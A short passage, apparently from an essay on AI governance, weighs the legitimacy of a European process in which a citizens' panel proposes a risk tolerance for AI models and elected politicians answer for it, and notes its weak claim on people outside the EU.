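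Under the European design, a citizens' panel proposes a risk tolerance and elected politicians are accountable for the result. This gives the design a stronger claim to authority than an assembly alone, and probably a stronger one than a regulator working without public advice. The claim would still carry little weight with people outside the EU, who would share the danger from any model the process allowed but could not vote for any of the politicians involved.
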